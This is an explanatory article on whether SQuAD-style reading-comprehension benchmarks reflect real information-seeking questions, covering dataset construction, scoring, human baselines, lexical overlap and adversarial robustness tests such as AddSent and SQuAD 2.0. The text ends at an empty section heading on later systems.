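# Do SQuAD-style question-answering benchmarks measure information-seeking? The evidence, and how Natural Questions was built in response

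## How SQuAD was made and what its scores mean

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each paired with an answer that appears word for word in the passage. Researchers at Stanford University released it in 2016 to train and test programs that answer questions about a text. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring rule, so research groups can compare their systems by score. Well over a hundred systems have entered its public ranking.

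The task is extractive question answering. A system receives a question and a passage, and has to mark the span, or continuous stretch of words, that answers the question. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) explain in *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of the field's datasets, that the format is popular because people have to write only the questions and can pick the answers out of the text, and because the limited range of possible answers makes it easier to define a correct one. Since every answer must appear in the passage, the format mostly excludes questions about an author's intentions or about what a text implies but doesn't state.

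### Information-seeking and probing questions

Rogers and colleagues regard the asker's intent as the most fundamental distinction among question-answering datasets. People ask information-seeking questions because they want an answer they don't know, and probing questions to test whether another person or a machine can find an answer they already know. Most questions typed into a search engine are information-seeking, while exam questions are probing. SQuAD's questions are also probing, because the people who wrote them had the passage, and therefore the answer, in front of them.

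Someone who lacks the answer has usually not seen the text that contains it, so they can't reuse its wording. Their question may be vague or rest on a false assumption, and they can't be sure that a given page contains an answer. Rogers and colleagues also point out that someone who already had the right paragraph would simply read it instead of asking a system.

Information-seeking questions aren't better for every purpose. Search queries tend to need simpler reasoning than some probing datasets demand, because people don't expect search engines to handle complicated questions and so don't ask them. A researcher testing a particular reading skill may do better to commission questions that target it.

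The wording of a single question often doesn't reveal which kind it is, either. "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?" is a SQuAD question, but a college applicant could easily ask it. Whether SQuAD resembles information-seeking therefore depends on how many of its questions someone seeking information might have asked, and on whether systems that do well on the other questions also do well on these.

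### How the Stanford team collected the questions

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) sorted the existing reading datasets into good ones that were too small and large ones that were artificial. MCTest, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories, had 2,640 questions. A dataset made from CNN and Daily Mail articles had 1.4 million, but a program had generated them by blanking out names in news summaries. The paper also lists two sets of questions from search logs, WikiQA with 3,047 questions and TREC-QA with 1,479. So the field had questions from people looking for information, but far too few to train the neural networks of the time. Paying people to write questions was a way to get a hundred thousand.

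The team started with the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest on PageRank, a measure of a page's prominence based on the links to it. It drew 536 of these at random, removed the pictures and tables, and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. It then randomly assigned 80% of the articles to a training set, 10% to a development set (which researchers use to check their systems as they build them), and 10% to a private test set.

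Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, wrote the questions. The researchers hired them on Amazon Mechanical Turk through a second service called Daemo. Workers had to live in the United States or Canada and have completed at least 1,000 tasks with a 97% acceptance rate. They earned $9 an hour. They were asked to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers, and the instructions suggested spending about four minutes per paragraph. At that pace, a worker who wrote all five would have about 48 seconds per question, including time to read the paragraph and mark the answer.

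The paper reproduces the screen that workers saw, with a paragraph about oxygen on it. Below the paragraph, the team encouraged workers to ask hard questions and reminded them to "avoid using the same words/phrases as in the paragraph". The team also disabled copying and pasting.

Stanford's online viewer *SQuAD2.0*, named after a later release that added unanswerable questions, shows the questions workers wrote about that paragraph. They include "What is the atomic number of the element oxygen?", "How many atoms combine to form dioxygen?" and "Compared to other elements, how abundant does oxygen rank?" A schoolchild might well want to know the atomic number, but people seem unlikely to ask how many atoms combine to form dioxygen unless they can already see the word "dioxygen".

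The SQuAD paper opens with a similar example. The passage defines precipitation as a product of condensing water vapour "that falls under gravity", and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The answer is "gravity". Rajpurkar and colleagues explain that a reader might find the part of the passage about precipitation falling, then work out that "under" introduces a cause here and not a place, which takes a little interpretation. Another question on the same passage names five of the six main forms of precipitation in the text and asks for the other, "graupel", so its writer had clearly read the list.

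The precautions on the worker's screen show that the designers foresaw that workers might reuse the passage's wording. But workers could still retype a phrase instead of pasting it, and even when they paraphrased, they knew the answer and which sentence contained it.

The finished dataset contained 107,785 question-answer pairs, an average of between four and five per paragraph. About a fifth of the answers in the development set are dates or other numbers, and about a third are names of people, places or other entities. Nearly another third are common noun phrases, such as "property damage".

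### Exact match and token F1

SQuAD reports two scores. Before computing either, the scoring program drops punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match is the percentage of a system's answers that are identical, after this clean-up, to a reference answer. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the system's answer and the reference answer as unordered bags of words and counts the words they share. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the system's answer. Recall is the number of shared words divided by the number in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean:

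F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and a system selects "movement of the monsoon trough". The two strings differ, so exact match is 0. Without the article, the system's answer has four words, two of which are in the reference, so precision is 2/4. The answer contains both reference words, so recall is 2/2. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

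When a question has several reference answers, the program compares the system's answer with each one and keeps the highest score, then averages these scores over all questions. In the oxygen paragraph, five workers answered a question about the compounds that oxygen most commonly forms. Three marked "oxides", one "oxide compounds" and one "oxide". A system that marks any of these gets full credit. Keeping the highest score removes many arbitrary penalties, but only where some worker happened to mark the same span as the system.

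Much of the difficulty in SQuAD is finding exactly where the answer starts and ends. The paper's own baseline, a logistic regression model with hand-designed features, picked the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time, but it often selected the wrong words within that sentence, so its F1 was only 51.0 and its exact match 40.4.

### Where the human score comes from

To measure human performance, the team needed more than one answer per question. It recruited more crowdworkers for the development and test sets, showed them the questions with the paragraphs, and asked them to mark the shortest span that answered each question. It recommended a speed of five questions in two minutes. Every question in these two sets had at least three answers in the end.

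Rajpurkar and colleagues then treated the second answer to each question as the human's attempt and the remaining answers as the references. This way, people scored 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the version 1.0 test set. For version 1.1, which most of the later competition used, Stanford's leaderboard lists the human score as 82.3 exact match and 91.2 F1.

So the human score measures how closely one hurried worker agrees with a few others. The paper reports that most mismatches came from workers including or leaving out inessential words. In its monsoon trough example, two people agreed on the answer but not on exactly which words to include. Scores by answer type fit this explanation. On the development set, human F1 was 93.9 for dates, which have obvious boundaries, and 82.4 for verb phrases, which don't.

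Sometimes the rule marks a correct answer as entirely wrong. Asked what two atoms of oxygen form under normal conditions, four workers marked "dioxygen" and a fifth marked "diatomic gas". The paragraph supports both answers. If the fifth worker is the designated human, the human scores zero on both exact match and F1, because the two phrases share no words. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a similar case, in which workers were asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". Full Fact thought the disagreement came from a badly defined question and had little to do with reading ability.

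The comparison with machines is uneven in other ways. A system's answer can match any of the three or more references, but the human's answer has one fewer to match because it is itself one of the references. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that checking one arbitrary annotator against the others probably underestimates people, and they suspect that modest pay lowered the score further. Systems also train on tens of thousands of examples of what SQuAD's workers considered a proper answer, while the workers themselves had no such practice and no feedback.

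Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested how much that practice helps. The graduate students and postdocs on the team each answered 500 training questions and compared their answers with the references. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the development set through the interface the crowdworkers had used. Their average F1 was 95.1, almost four points above the official human score. They were motivated academics, so practice may not explain the whole gain, but the result shows that people can score higher than the official figure.

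### When systems passed it

Models surpassed the official human score in 2018, first on exact match and almost nine months later on F1. The dates and scores below come from Stanford's leaderboard for version 1.1.

| Entry | Date | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (official human score) | – | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| r-net+, Microsoft Research Asia | 3 January 2018 | 82.7 | 88.5 |
| SLQA+, Alibaba | 5 January 2018 | 82.4 | 88.6 |
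| nlnet, Microsoft Research Asia | 26 September 2018 | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| BERT, Google | 5 October 2018 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| ANNA, LG AI Research | 24 July 2021 | 90.6 | 95.7 |

Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported Alibaba's January score of 82.44 against the human 82.304, a margin of about 13 questions on a test set of 9,533. Both January systems were still more than two points behind the workers on F1. Most likely, they had become slightly better than a single worker at reproducing the preferred boundaries of an answer but still missed the answer altogether more often.

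Machines have almost no lead over the practised readers. XLNet, the best system that Miller and colleagues tested, matched the readers' 95.1 F1, and the top entry of 2021 scored only 0.6 points higher. That is still a large improvement on the 51.0 that software started from in 2016. The best systems do about as well as careful people on short factual questions whose answers are always in the paragraph.

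Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on fresh Wikipedia articles and ran more than 100 of the competing systems on the new questions. F1 changed by 1.5 points on average. XLNet fell to 92.3 and the practised readers to 92.4. The systems' high scores were therefore not the result of tuning to one over-used test set, and a high SQuAD score does predict success on more questions made in the same way.

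The main dispute is whether a SQuAD score predicts anything else, and critics make two charges that are often confused. The first is that SQuAD's questions are unlike those of people who want to know something, so a system might excel on SQuAD and disappoint its users. Google built Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs real Google search queries with Wikipedia pages, in response to this charge. The second is that the score overstates reading ability even on SQuAD's own questions, because a system can often find the right span from surface clues, such as a date near a few familiar words, without working out what the passage means. Either charge could be true without the other, because the same shortcuts can work on real search queries, and a contrived question can still take careful reading to answer.

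## Comparing the wording of the questions

Reading sample questions is the simplest way to check whether SQuAD's questions resemble those of people looking for information. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) includes one from each of five datasets. The sample Google query is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" The sample SQuAD question is "Other than the Automobile Club of Southern California ..."

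The person using Google had come across a term and asked only what it meant. The answer, "Zone Improvement Plan", shares no words with the question. Anyone reading the SQuAD question learns that two motoring clubs simplified something, that one of them was the Automobile Club of Southern California, and that the other also belongs to AAA, the American federation of such clubs. It's hard to imagine someone who knows all this and lacks only the name of the second club. "The divide" can't be understood without the passage, and the answer, "California State Automobile Association", repeats two words from the question.

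### Where hints and borrowed words come from

Lee and colleagues distinguish between knowing the answer and seeing the text that contains it. Knowing the answer is enough to lead a writer to put hints in the question. The people who wrote the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions from the web, knew the answers but didn't work from a set passage. One of them asked what L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood, and added that Baum was the "author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz". That helps a quiz contestant, but someone curious about Baum's house probably already knows who he was.

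SQuAD's workers also had the passage in front of them, which Lee and colleagues blame for "artificially large lexical overlap". Lexical overlap is the share of words that a question has in common with the text that answers it. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a dataset of questions in 11 languages, attributes the overlap to priming, the tendency of people who have just read a sentence to reuse its words and grammar. Someone who hasn't read the sentence often phrases things differently, and may also be vague. The paper's example is "What is sugar made from?", which could be a request for a chemical formula or for the name of a plant. A worker writing that question from a paragraph about sugar cane would know they meant the plant.

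Even the TyDi QA workers showed signs of this borrowing, though they saw only the first 100 characters of an article and had to ask something that this snippet didn't answer. Clark and colleagues checked 100 of the workers' questions and found that every one shared a word or two with the snippet, usually a name. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since a question about apples has to mention apples.

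### Shared words in SQuAD

Rajpurkar and colleagues quote the SQuAD question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" The passage contains "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." Six of the question's eight words, all except "who" and "went", appear there in the same order. A program could align the two sentences and return the word in the position of "who" without any information about Wittenberg or the meaning of "thronged".

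Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the Wittenberg pair to illustrate the low end of a scale they call syntactic divergence, where it scores 0. Their program finds a word that appears in both the question and the answer sentence. It traces the grammatical links from that word to the question word in one and to the answer in the other, then counts the insertions and deletions needed to turn one path into the other.

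A pair with a score of 6 looks much harder. The question is about the impact of "the high school education movement" on "the presence of skilled workers", and the passage mentions "an increase in skilled workers" during that movement. A reader has to recognise that an increase is an impact. But "high", "school", "education", "movement", "skilled" and "workers" all appear in both, so a program could still find the right sentence by matching words. The scale measures only grammar, so a high score doesn't mean that the worker used their own words.

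The team also examined 192 questions by hand, four from each of the 48 articles in the development set. They gave each question one or more labels describing the difficulties a reader faces in connecting it to its answer.

| Difficulty | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different grammar | 64.1% | The question asks which Shakespeare scholar is on the faculty; the passage lists the faculty |
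| Synonyms | 33.3% | "called" in the question, "referred to" in the passage |
| Several sentences | 13.6% | "They" in the passage stands for galleries named earlier |
| World knowledge | 9.1% | "governing bodies" in the question, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union in the passage |
| Ambiguity or a doubtful answer | 6.1% | "the main goal" in the question, "a major goal" in the passage |

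Rajpurkar and colleagues stress that every question differed from its passage in vocabulary or grammar. But their figures also support the critics' case. Synonyms and world knowledge together account for at most 42.4% of the questions, so in most cases the important words were probably already in the passage. Around 86% of the questions didn't require combining sentences. Some questions labeled as using synonyms also match the passage closely. In the example given for that label, "What is the Rankine cycle sometimes called?", five of the seven words appear in the sentence that answers it.

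In 2016, with the help of such clues, the team's simple logistic regression model picked the right sentence in 79.3% of cases. The oxygen paragraph that workers saw on their screens has seven sentences, so a random choice there would be right about one time in seven. One of the model's inputs was a count of the words that the question shared with each sentence, with rarer words given more weight. Rajpurkar and colleagues credit the matching words and word pairs with helping the model choose the sentence.

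Shared words alone weren't enough to find the answer. A cruder baseline, which looked for the greatest word overlap and then for the best-placed phrase, reached an F1 of only about 20. Removing the matching-word counts from the regression model lowered its F1 on the development set from 51.0 to 48.1, while removing the grammatical paths lowered it to 46.4. Those paths also start from a word that the question and the sentence share, so the comparison probably understates how much the model relied on overlap. The model's scores fell as the grammar of the question and passage diverged, but people's scores didn't, so the model relied on a grammatical similarity that people didn't need. The wording of the questions can't show whether the neural networks that later passed the human score also relied on it.

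### Overlap compared with other datasets

People who don't know the answer also use some of its words, so a count for SQuAD means little without a comparison. Clark and colleagues provide one. They counted the words each question shared with a 200-character window of text around its answer, leaving out the 100 most frequent words, such as "the" and "of", because these indicate little about a question's subject.

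TyDi QA compares its questions with those in two datasets whose question writers had seen the answers. XQuAD consists of 1,190 SQuAD questions and their translations into ten languages, so its English figure directly measures SQuAD questions. MLQA has about 12,000 English questions in the SQuAD style, with versions in other languages.

| Average number of shared words | XQuAD | MLQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
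| English | 1.52 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Arabic | 1.29 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Russian | 1.13 | – | 0.16 |

In English, SQuAD questions share on average four times as many words with the text around the answer as TyDi QA questions do. English TyDi QA questions average 0.38 shared words, so at least 62% of them share none. The Wittenberg question shares about four words, not counting "to", which is well above the SQuAD average, so it isn't typical.

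The English row gives the fairest comparison because XQuAD's translators saw each question together with its passage, which may have led them to choose matching words in the other languages.

One weakness of the method is that it doesn't adjust for question length, and a longer question has more chances to match. TyDi QA's English questions average 7.1 words. For length alone to explain a fourfold difference, SQuAD's questions would have to average about 28 words, and even the Automobile Club question has only 18. A second weakness is the short window. If an article names its subject at the top and answers the question much further down, the name won't count. This could lower TyDi QA's figure, because its questions were about whole articles rather than single paragraphs. But when people search for information, the name they know can also be far from the sentence they need.

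Clark and colleagues also counted how the English questions in the two datasets begin. "What" questions make up 51% of SQuAD and 30% of TyDi QA, while "when" and "where" questions together make up 13% of SQuAD and 28% of TyDi QA. Yes/no questions are 10% of TyDi QA but less than 1% of SQuAD. The answer format probably matters as much as priming for this last difference. A SQuAD answer has to be marked in the passage, and passages rarely contain a "yes", so some things that people want to know had almost no chance of getting into SQuAD, however its workers phrased their questions.

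### Asking people which questions sound natural

Counting words can't detect questions phrased independently but that nobody would ask. Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *MONACO*, built a benchmark called MoNaCo by paying workers to write questions on behalf of imagined people, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. They then asked people to judge whether the questions were believable.

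Their judges were 18 graduate students in natural language processing and data management. The 900 questions came from nine benchmarks, 100 from each, and the students weren't told which benchmark a question came from. For each question, a student chose whether the most likely writer was an expert, a regular user or a rule-based computer script, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the person asking already knew the answer.

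Google's Natural Questions ranked as the most natural. The students attributed 7% of its questions to a machine and 13% to an expert, leaving 80% for regular users. For MoNaCo, they attributed 20% to a machine and 49% to an expert, leaving 31% for regular users.

Wolfson and colleagues had classed DROP, Mintaka, FanOutQA and Natural Questions as natural in advance. These benchmarks tended to get fewer "machine" labels and lower ratings for already knowing the answer. HotpotQA, MuSiQue, QAMPARI and QUEST, all partly machine-generated, tended to score higher on both measures. A question such as "Who is the sibling of the producer of Embedded in Baghdad?" shows why, since someone interested in the producer's family would normally use the producer's name. MoNaCo's results were much closer to those of the natural group.

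SQuAD wasn't one of the nine, so the study offers no direct evidence about it. The judgements are also rough. People wrote all the questions in Natural Questions and MoNaCo, so every "machine" label on these two sets was wrong, and the students gave that label to one MoNaCo question in five. Eighteen students judged 50 questions each, which gave only one judgement per question, so we can't tell whether two students would have agreed. Students of natural language processing may also recognise the style of a well-known benchmark.

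Even a perfect judge of naturalness could only tell whether someone might plausibly ask a question. MoNaCo's workers wrote for pay, and most of their questions still passed as human. Classifications of DROP also conflict, since Wolfson and colleagues class it as natural, while Clark and colleagues group it with datasets that verify knowledge. A dataset could therefore do well in such a study even if none of its question writers wanted the answers. A bad result is more informative, because if readers can't imagine a person asking most of the questions, the dataset is unlikely to represent what users ask.

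### The defence of probing questions

None of this is a problem if a benchmark doesn't have to imitate users. In *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber (2021) argue that researchers have two good reasons for asking computers questions. In what they call the Cranfield tradition, which goes back to Cyril Cleverdon's comparisons of library card indexes at Cranfield, researchers value systems that satisfy their users. In the Manchester tradition, named partly for Alan Turing's work in Manchester, researchers use questions to find out how capable the answerer is, as exams and quiz shows do with people.

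One of their examples is the Winograd schema. A trophy won't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the question is what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Nobody would ask this to get information, but it is a good test because the two versions differ by only one word, so a program can't tell them apart by counting the words that the question and text share.

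Rogers and colleagues doubt that there is a natural mix of questions for a benchmark to copy. Google searches don't represent everything a person asks in a day, and people ask questions for many reasons besides wanting information. Users hold back their harder questions, as Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber also note, so a benchmark made only from today's queries would leave out questions that people might ask a better system.

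Lee and colleagues defend SQuAD on practical grounds. They call the hints and overlap "properties of the datasets rather than actionable criticisms", because researchers needed such methods to collect questions in bulk and it isn't clear how anyone could afford to build a dataset without bias. Datasets of real queries are biased too. The person who asked doesn't supply the answer, so annotators have to look for it with automatic tools, which biases the dataset towards what those tools find. Still, Lee and colleagues consider the biases of SQuAD and TriviaQA "arguably more problematic", and they got different results on the two kinds of dataset when they tested search methods.

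SQuAD's questions are unlike those of people seeking information. These arguments answer that criticism well, because Rajpurkar and colleagues presented SQuAD as a test of reading comprehension, and such a test doesn't need questions like the ones people type into a search engine. The criticism still applies when people use SQuAD scores to predict how well a system will serve its users.

The defence is much weaker against the charge that surface clues inflate the score. Such clues are a bigger problem for a reading test than for a sample of user queries, because a reading test is meant to measure whether the answerer understood the text. If real users' questions happen to share words with their answers, a system that exploits the overlap still serves those users.

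Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber defend probing questions in general, but they also make this criticism of SQuAD. In their view, SQuAD's workers knew the answers, as quiz writers do, but didn't take the care that a good test requires. Priming made exploitable clues more common, and the workers wrote each question as quickly as they could. Trivia writers, by contrast, often take pride in a well-made question, and the designer of the Winograd challenge tried to rule out "cheap tricks". Lee and colleagues may be right that better questions would have cost too much at this scale. That would explain the clues, but it wouldn't make the scores a more reliable measure of reading.

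## Tests that change what the system reads

In 2017 and 2018, several research groups tested whether systems rely on the clues in SQuAD's wording by removing text from its questions and passages or adding text to them. Most of these systems had learned the task almost entirely from SQuAD's training questions. They predate BERT and other pretrained models, which first learn from a huge amount of ordinary text. Except in the last part of this section, the results below therefore come from an early generation of systems.

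### Withholding the question or the passage

A system that can answer without seeing the question, or without seeing the passage, isn't reading in any useful sense. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested systems under both conditions on five datasets. For the passage-only version, they kept each passage and its answer but attached a random question. For the question-only version of SQuAD, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the answers to that passage's questions among them, because a system that answers by marking a span can only give an answer that appears in the text.

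Three of the other datasets consist of sentences with a word or name missing. CNN takes them from summaries of news stories, Who-did-What from the opening sentences of news articles, and the Children's Book Test from stories. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores for QANet, then among the best systems on the leaderboard. The others are accuracies for the Gated Attention Reader.

| Dataset | Possible answers | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
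|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Any span | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | About 26 | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | About 3.5 | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test (names) | 10 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |

On parts of some other datasets, systems did about as well without the passage as with it. When the missing word in the Children's Book Test was a verb or a preposition, a second system did slightly better without the story. On one of the 20 artificial tasks in the fifth dataset, bAbI, a system reached 91% from the question alone, against 93% with the full input. By comparison, Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed".

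The answer format probably explains much of this result. A 150-word passage contains more than 11,000 possible spans, so a blind guess is almost always wrong. In Who-did-What, a blind guess among three or four names is right nearly 30% of the time. The experiment does rule out the crudest explanation of SQuAD scores, that systems ignored either the question or the passage entirely. But a system could still have used only a little of each.

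### How little of each is enough

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested how much of the question BiDAF, a neural system that once had the best score on SQuAD, needed to see. They gave it the whole passage but only the beginning of each question. With one word, its F1 was 14.9, about what QANet got with a random question. With two words it was 25.0, with four it was 44.6, and with the whole question it was 77.2. SQuAD questions average about 12 words, so with about a third of an average question, BiDAF got more than half of its full-question score.

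One of their examples comes from a passage about the Bond film *Spectre*: "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one date, November 2014, so the word "when" is enough to find the answer. Given only the first two words of each question, BiDAF got at least half marks on 22.4% of SQuAD's questions.

In the second test, Sugawara and colleagues found the passage sentence that shared the most words with each question, ignoring very common words and differences in word endings. That sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of questions, although passages have about five sentences on average. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest.

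They then defined a question as "hard" if BiDAF scored zero when given only the question's first two words and the answer wasn't in the sentence most similar to the question. In SQuAD, 15.7% of questions qualified, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2. A system could therefore fail every hard question and still score 84 overall.

The 45.2 may partly reflect difficulties unrelated to shortcuts, because BiDAF's failures helped to select the hard questions. The researchers labeled 30 questions from each part by hand for what they required, without knowing which part each came from. After they set aside unsuitable questions, matching words was enough for 13 of 22 easy questions but only 5 of 23 hard ones. Outside knowledge mattered for 5 easy questions and 11 hard ones. The hard questions didn't need several sentences more often than the easy ones. Four of the 30 hard questions also had more than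 one defensible answer, compared with one of the 30 easy ones, so the scoring rule probably explains part of the low score.

Sugawara and colleagues also ran BiDAF on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of real search queries. Given only the first two words of each query, the model reached 69% of its full score, compared with 32% on SQuAD. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because MS MARCO queries average only six words and the dataset uses a different score. Still, when they labeled the easy queries by hand, matching words was enough to answer 25 of the 28 suitable ones. Shortcuts evidently remain even when the questions come from people who want the answer.

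In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) examined how much of a passage is needed to answer a question. They checked 50 SQuAD questions by hand. One was unanswerable from the passage because it required knowing that Charles Dickens was a Victorian author. Of the other 49, 45 (92%) could be answered from a single sentence. The sample is small, but the figure is close to the SQuAD team's estimate of about 86%.

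Results from a system called DCN+ confirmed this. It reached an F1 of 83.1 with full paragraphs and 85.1 when Min and colleagues trained and tested it on only the sentence containing the answer. Giving the system that sentence is a big hint, but the sentence is usually easy to find. A standard formula that weights matching words picked the right one 81.2% of the time, and a trained selector did so 91.2% of the time.

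Somebody who wants to know when a treaty was signed also needs only one sentence, so not all of this counts against SQuAD. Min and colleagues also found that SQuAD's scoring sometimes marked correct answers wrong. They looked at 50 questions that DCN+ got wrong on exact match despite having the right sentence, and in 29 of them its answer was correct but worded differently from the reference. The score can therefore understate how often a system is right, even when it makes the system seem to read more than it does.

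### Adding a misleading sentence

The best-known of these experiments, in Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), added to the end of the passage a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. A system that only looks for words from the question near a suitable name should choose the new sentence, which a careful reader should ignore.

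Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
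3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the English, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer.

AddSent then tries each approved sentence on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder method, AddOneSent, picks one of the approved sentences at random, without testing them on the system.

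Jia and Liang ran 16 published systems on 1,000 questions from the development set. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. The individual scores they report under AddOneSent average 46.6. No system did well under AddSent, including the best on ordinary SQuAD, an ensemble called ReasoNet, which fell from 81.1 to 39.4.

The researchers examined questions that four systems had answered correctly before the extra sentence was added but got wrong afterward. In 96.6% of these errors, the system took its answer from the added sentence, as the researchers had expected. For example, one passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. BiDAF correctly answered Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean after the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

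People coped much better. Crowdworkers, with three voting on each question, scored 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 under AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent. Most of the drop under AddSent came from its scoring, which counts the worst result out of up to five versions. People who answer the same question five times will sometimes make a mistake, and only 27.3% of their new errors came from the added sentence.

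A harsher experiment on the same four systems added ten words of gibberish to the passage, chosen by trial and error from common words and words in the question. Average F1 fell to 6.7, compared with 46.1 when the gibberish contained only common words. This is further evidence that the systems favored text containing words from the question, though gibberish is a less natural test of reading than a grammatical sentence.

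To make BiDAF harder to mislead, Jia and Liang trained it on passages with misleading sentences, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage and to reject names, such as Jeff Dean, that were fake answers in its training data.

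### How much of the score is inflated?

The experiment shows that these systems often couldn't distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that merely resembles it, so a high SQuAD score didn't require that ability. It doesn't show how the systems found their correct answers when the misleading sentence was absent, so the drop from 75 to 36 doesn't support the conclusion that 39 points of the average score were fake.

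AddSent searches for the worst case, and the human results show that this alone can lower scores by several points. AddOneSent is the fairer measure, and scores on it fall by about 29 points on average. Even that drop doesn't measure the share of answers that came from shortcuts. A system might combine several kinds of evidence, some grammatical and some based on matching words, and get the original question right because they all agree. A sentence designed to exploit the word matching could then lead it to a wrong answer, even though it had been using some of the grammar.

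The questions that the systems still answered correctly don't prove that they were reading the passage, either. Jia and Liang found that the systems tended to stay correct when the question copied a phrase from the passage. Among the questions that a BiDAF ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it newly got wrong. The systems may have answered some questions correctly just because the true sentence matched the question better than the fake one did.

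Tests with shortened questions have a similar limit. If BiDAF can answer from "when did", those words are sufficient, but BiDAF may still have used the rest of the question when it had it. A person could also answer from "when" if the passage contained only one date, and that wouldn't show that the person can't read.

"Inflated" is easier to measure if it means a model would score lower on unaltered questions where a given clue doesn't help. Sugawara and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for one clue, which is that the answer lies in the sentence most similar to the question. BiDAF scored 77.2 overall and 66.4 on questions whose answers lay outside that sentence, so the clue may have added about 11 points. But questions without it may also be harder or more ambiguous in other ways, which would make 11 too high. They can also contain other clues, such as a lone date, which would make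 11 too low as an estimate for shortcuts in general.

How much this matters to users depends on the text the system reads. A paragraph about one Super Bowl rarely contains a near-identical sentence about another, so matching words works well there. A large collection of web pages contains many near-identical sentences about different years, teams and companies, so a system that relies on matching words would have more trouble, even if every question came from someone who wanted the answer.

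### SQuAD 2.0 as a repair

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, blamed part of the problem on SQuAD's guarantee that every passage contains the answer. This means a system only has to choose the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the passage supports the answer. Their SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that the passages don't answer, and systems earn credit on these only by declining to answer.

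The team again hired crowdworkers. For each paragraph of a SQuAD article, they wrote up to five questions that the paragraph couldn't answer. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, because a system could reject a random question about another topic for having no words in common with the passage. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a company if the question asked for a company. Workers saw the original SQuAD questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style. The team suggested seven minutes per paragraph, paid $10.50 an hour, and dropped the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article.

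One passage mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A system that looks for the name of a law near the word "treaty" will probably answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act."

The team inspected 100 of the new questions from the development set. In 21%, the worker had swapped a name, number or date, and in 20% the worker had used an antonym. Other questions added or removed a negation, set a condition that nothing in the passage met, or asked about something the passage didn't cover. About 7% were answerable after all.

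The best system they tested had an F1 of 85.8 on the old test and 66.3 on the new one, where people scored 89.5. Even 66.3 slightly overstates the system's ability, because nearly half of the new test questions have no answer, so a program that always declined would score 48.9. The unanswerable questions written by workers were much harder for the system than ones generated by a program. It scored 89.6 when the program made them by swapping words, as in the first step of AddSent, and 67.6 on the human-written ones in the development set.

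SQuAD 2.0 therefore made one shortcut much less effective, at least for the systems of 2018. It did not make the questions more like those of people seeking information, because its workers had still read the paragraph and deliberately wrote unanswerable questions that looked answerable. Someone who hasn't seen the page may also ask a question it doesn't answer, but not on purpose.

### Results for later systems

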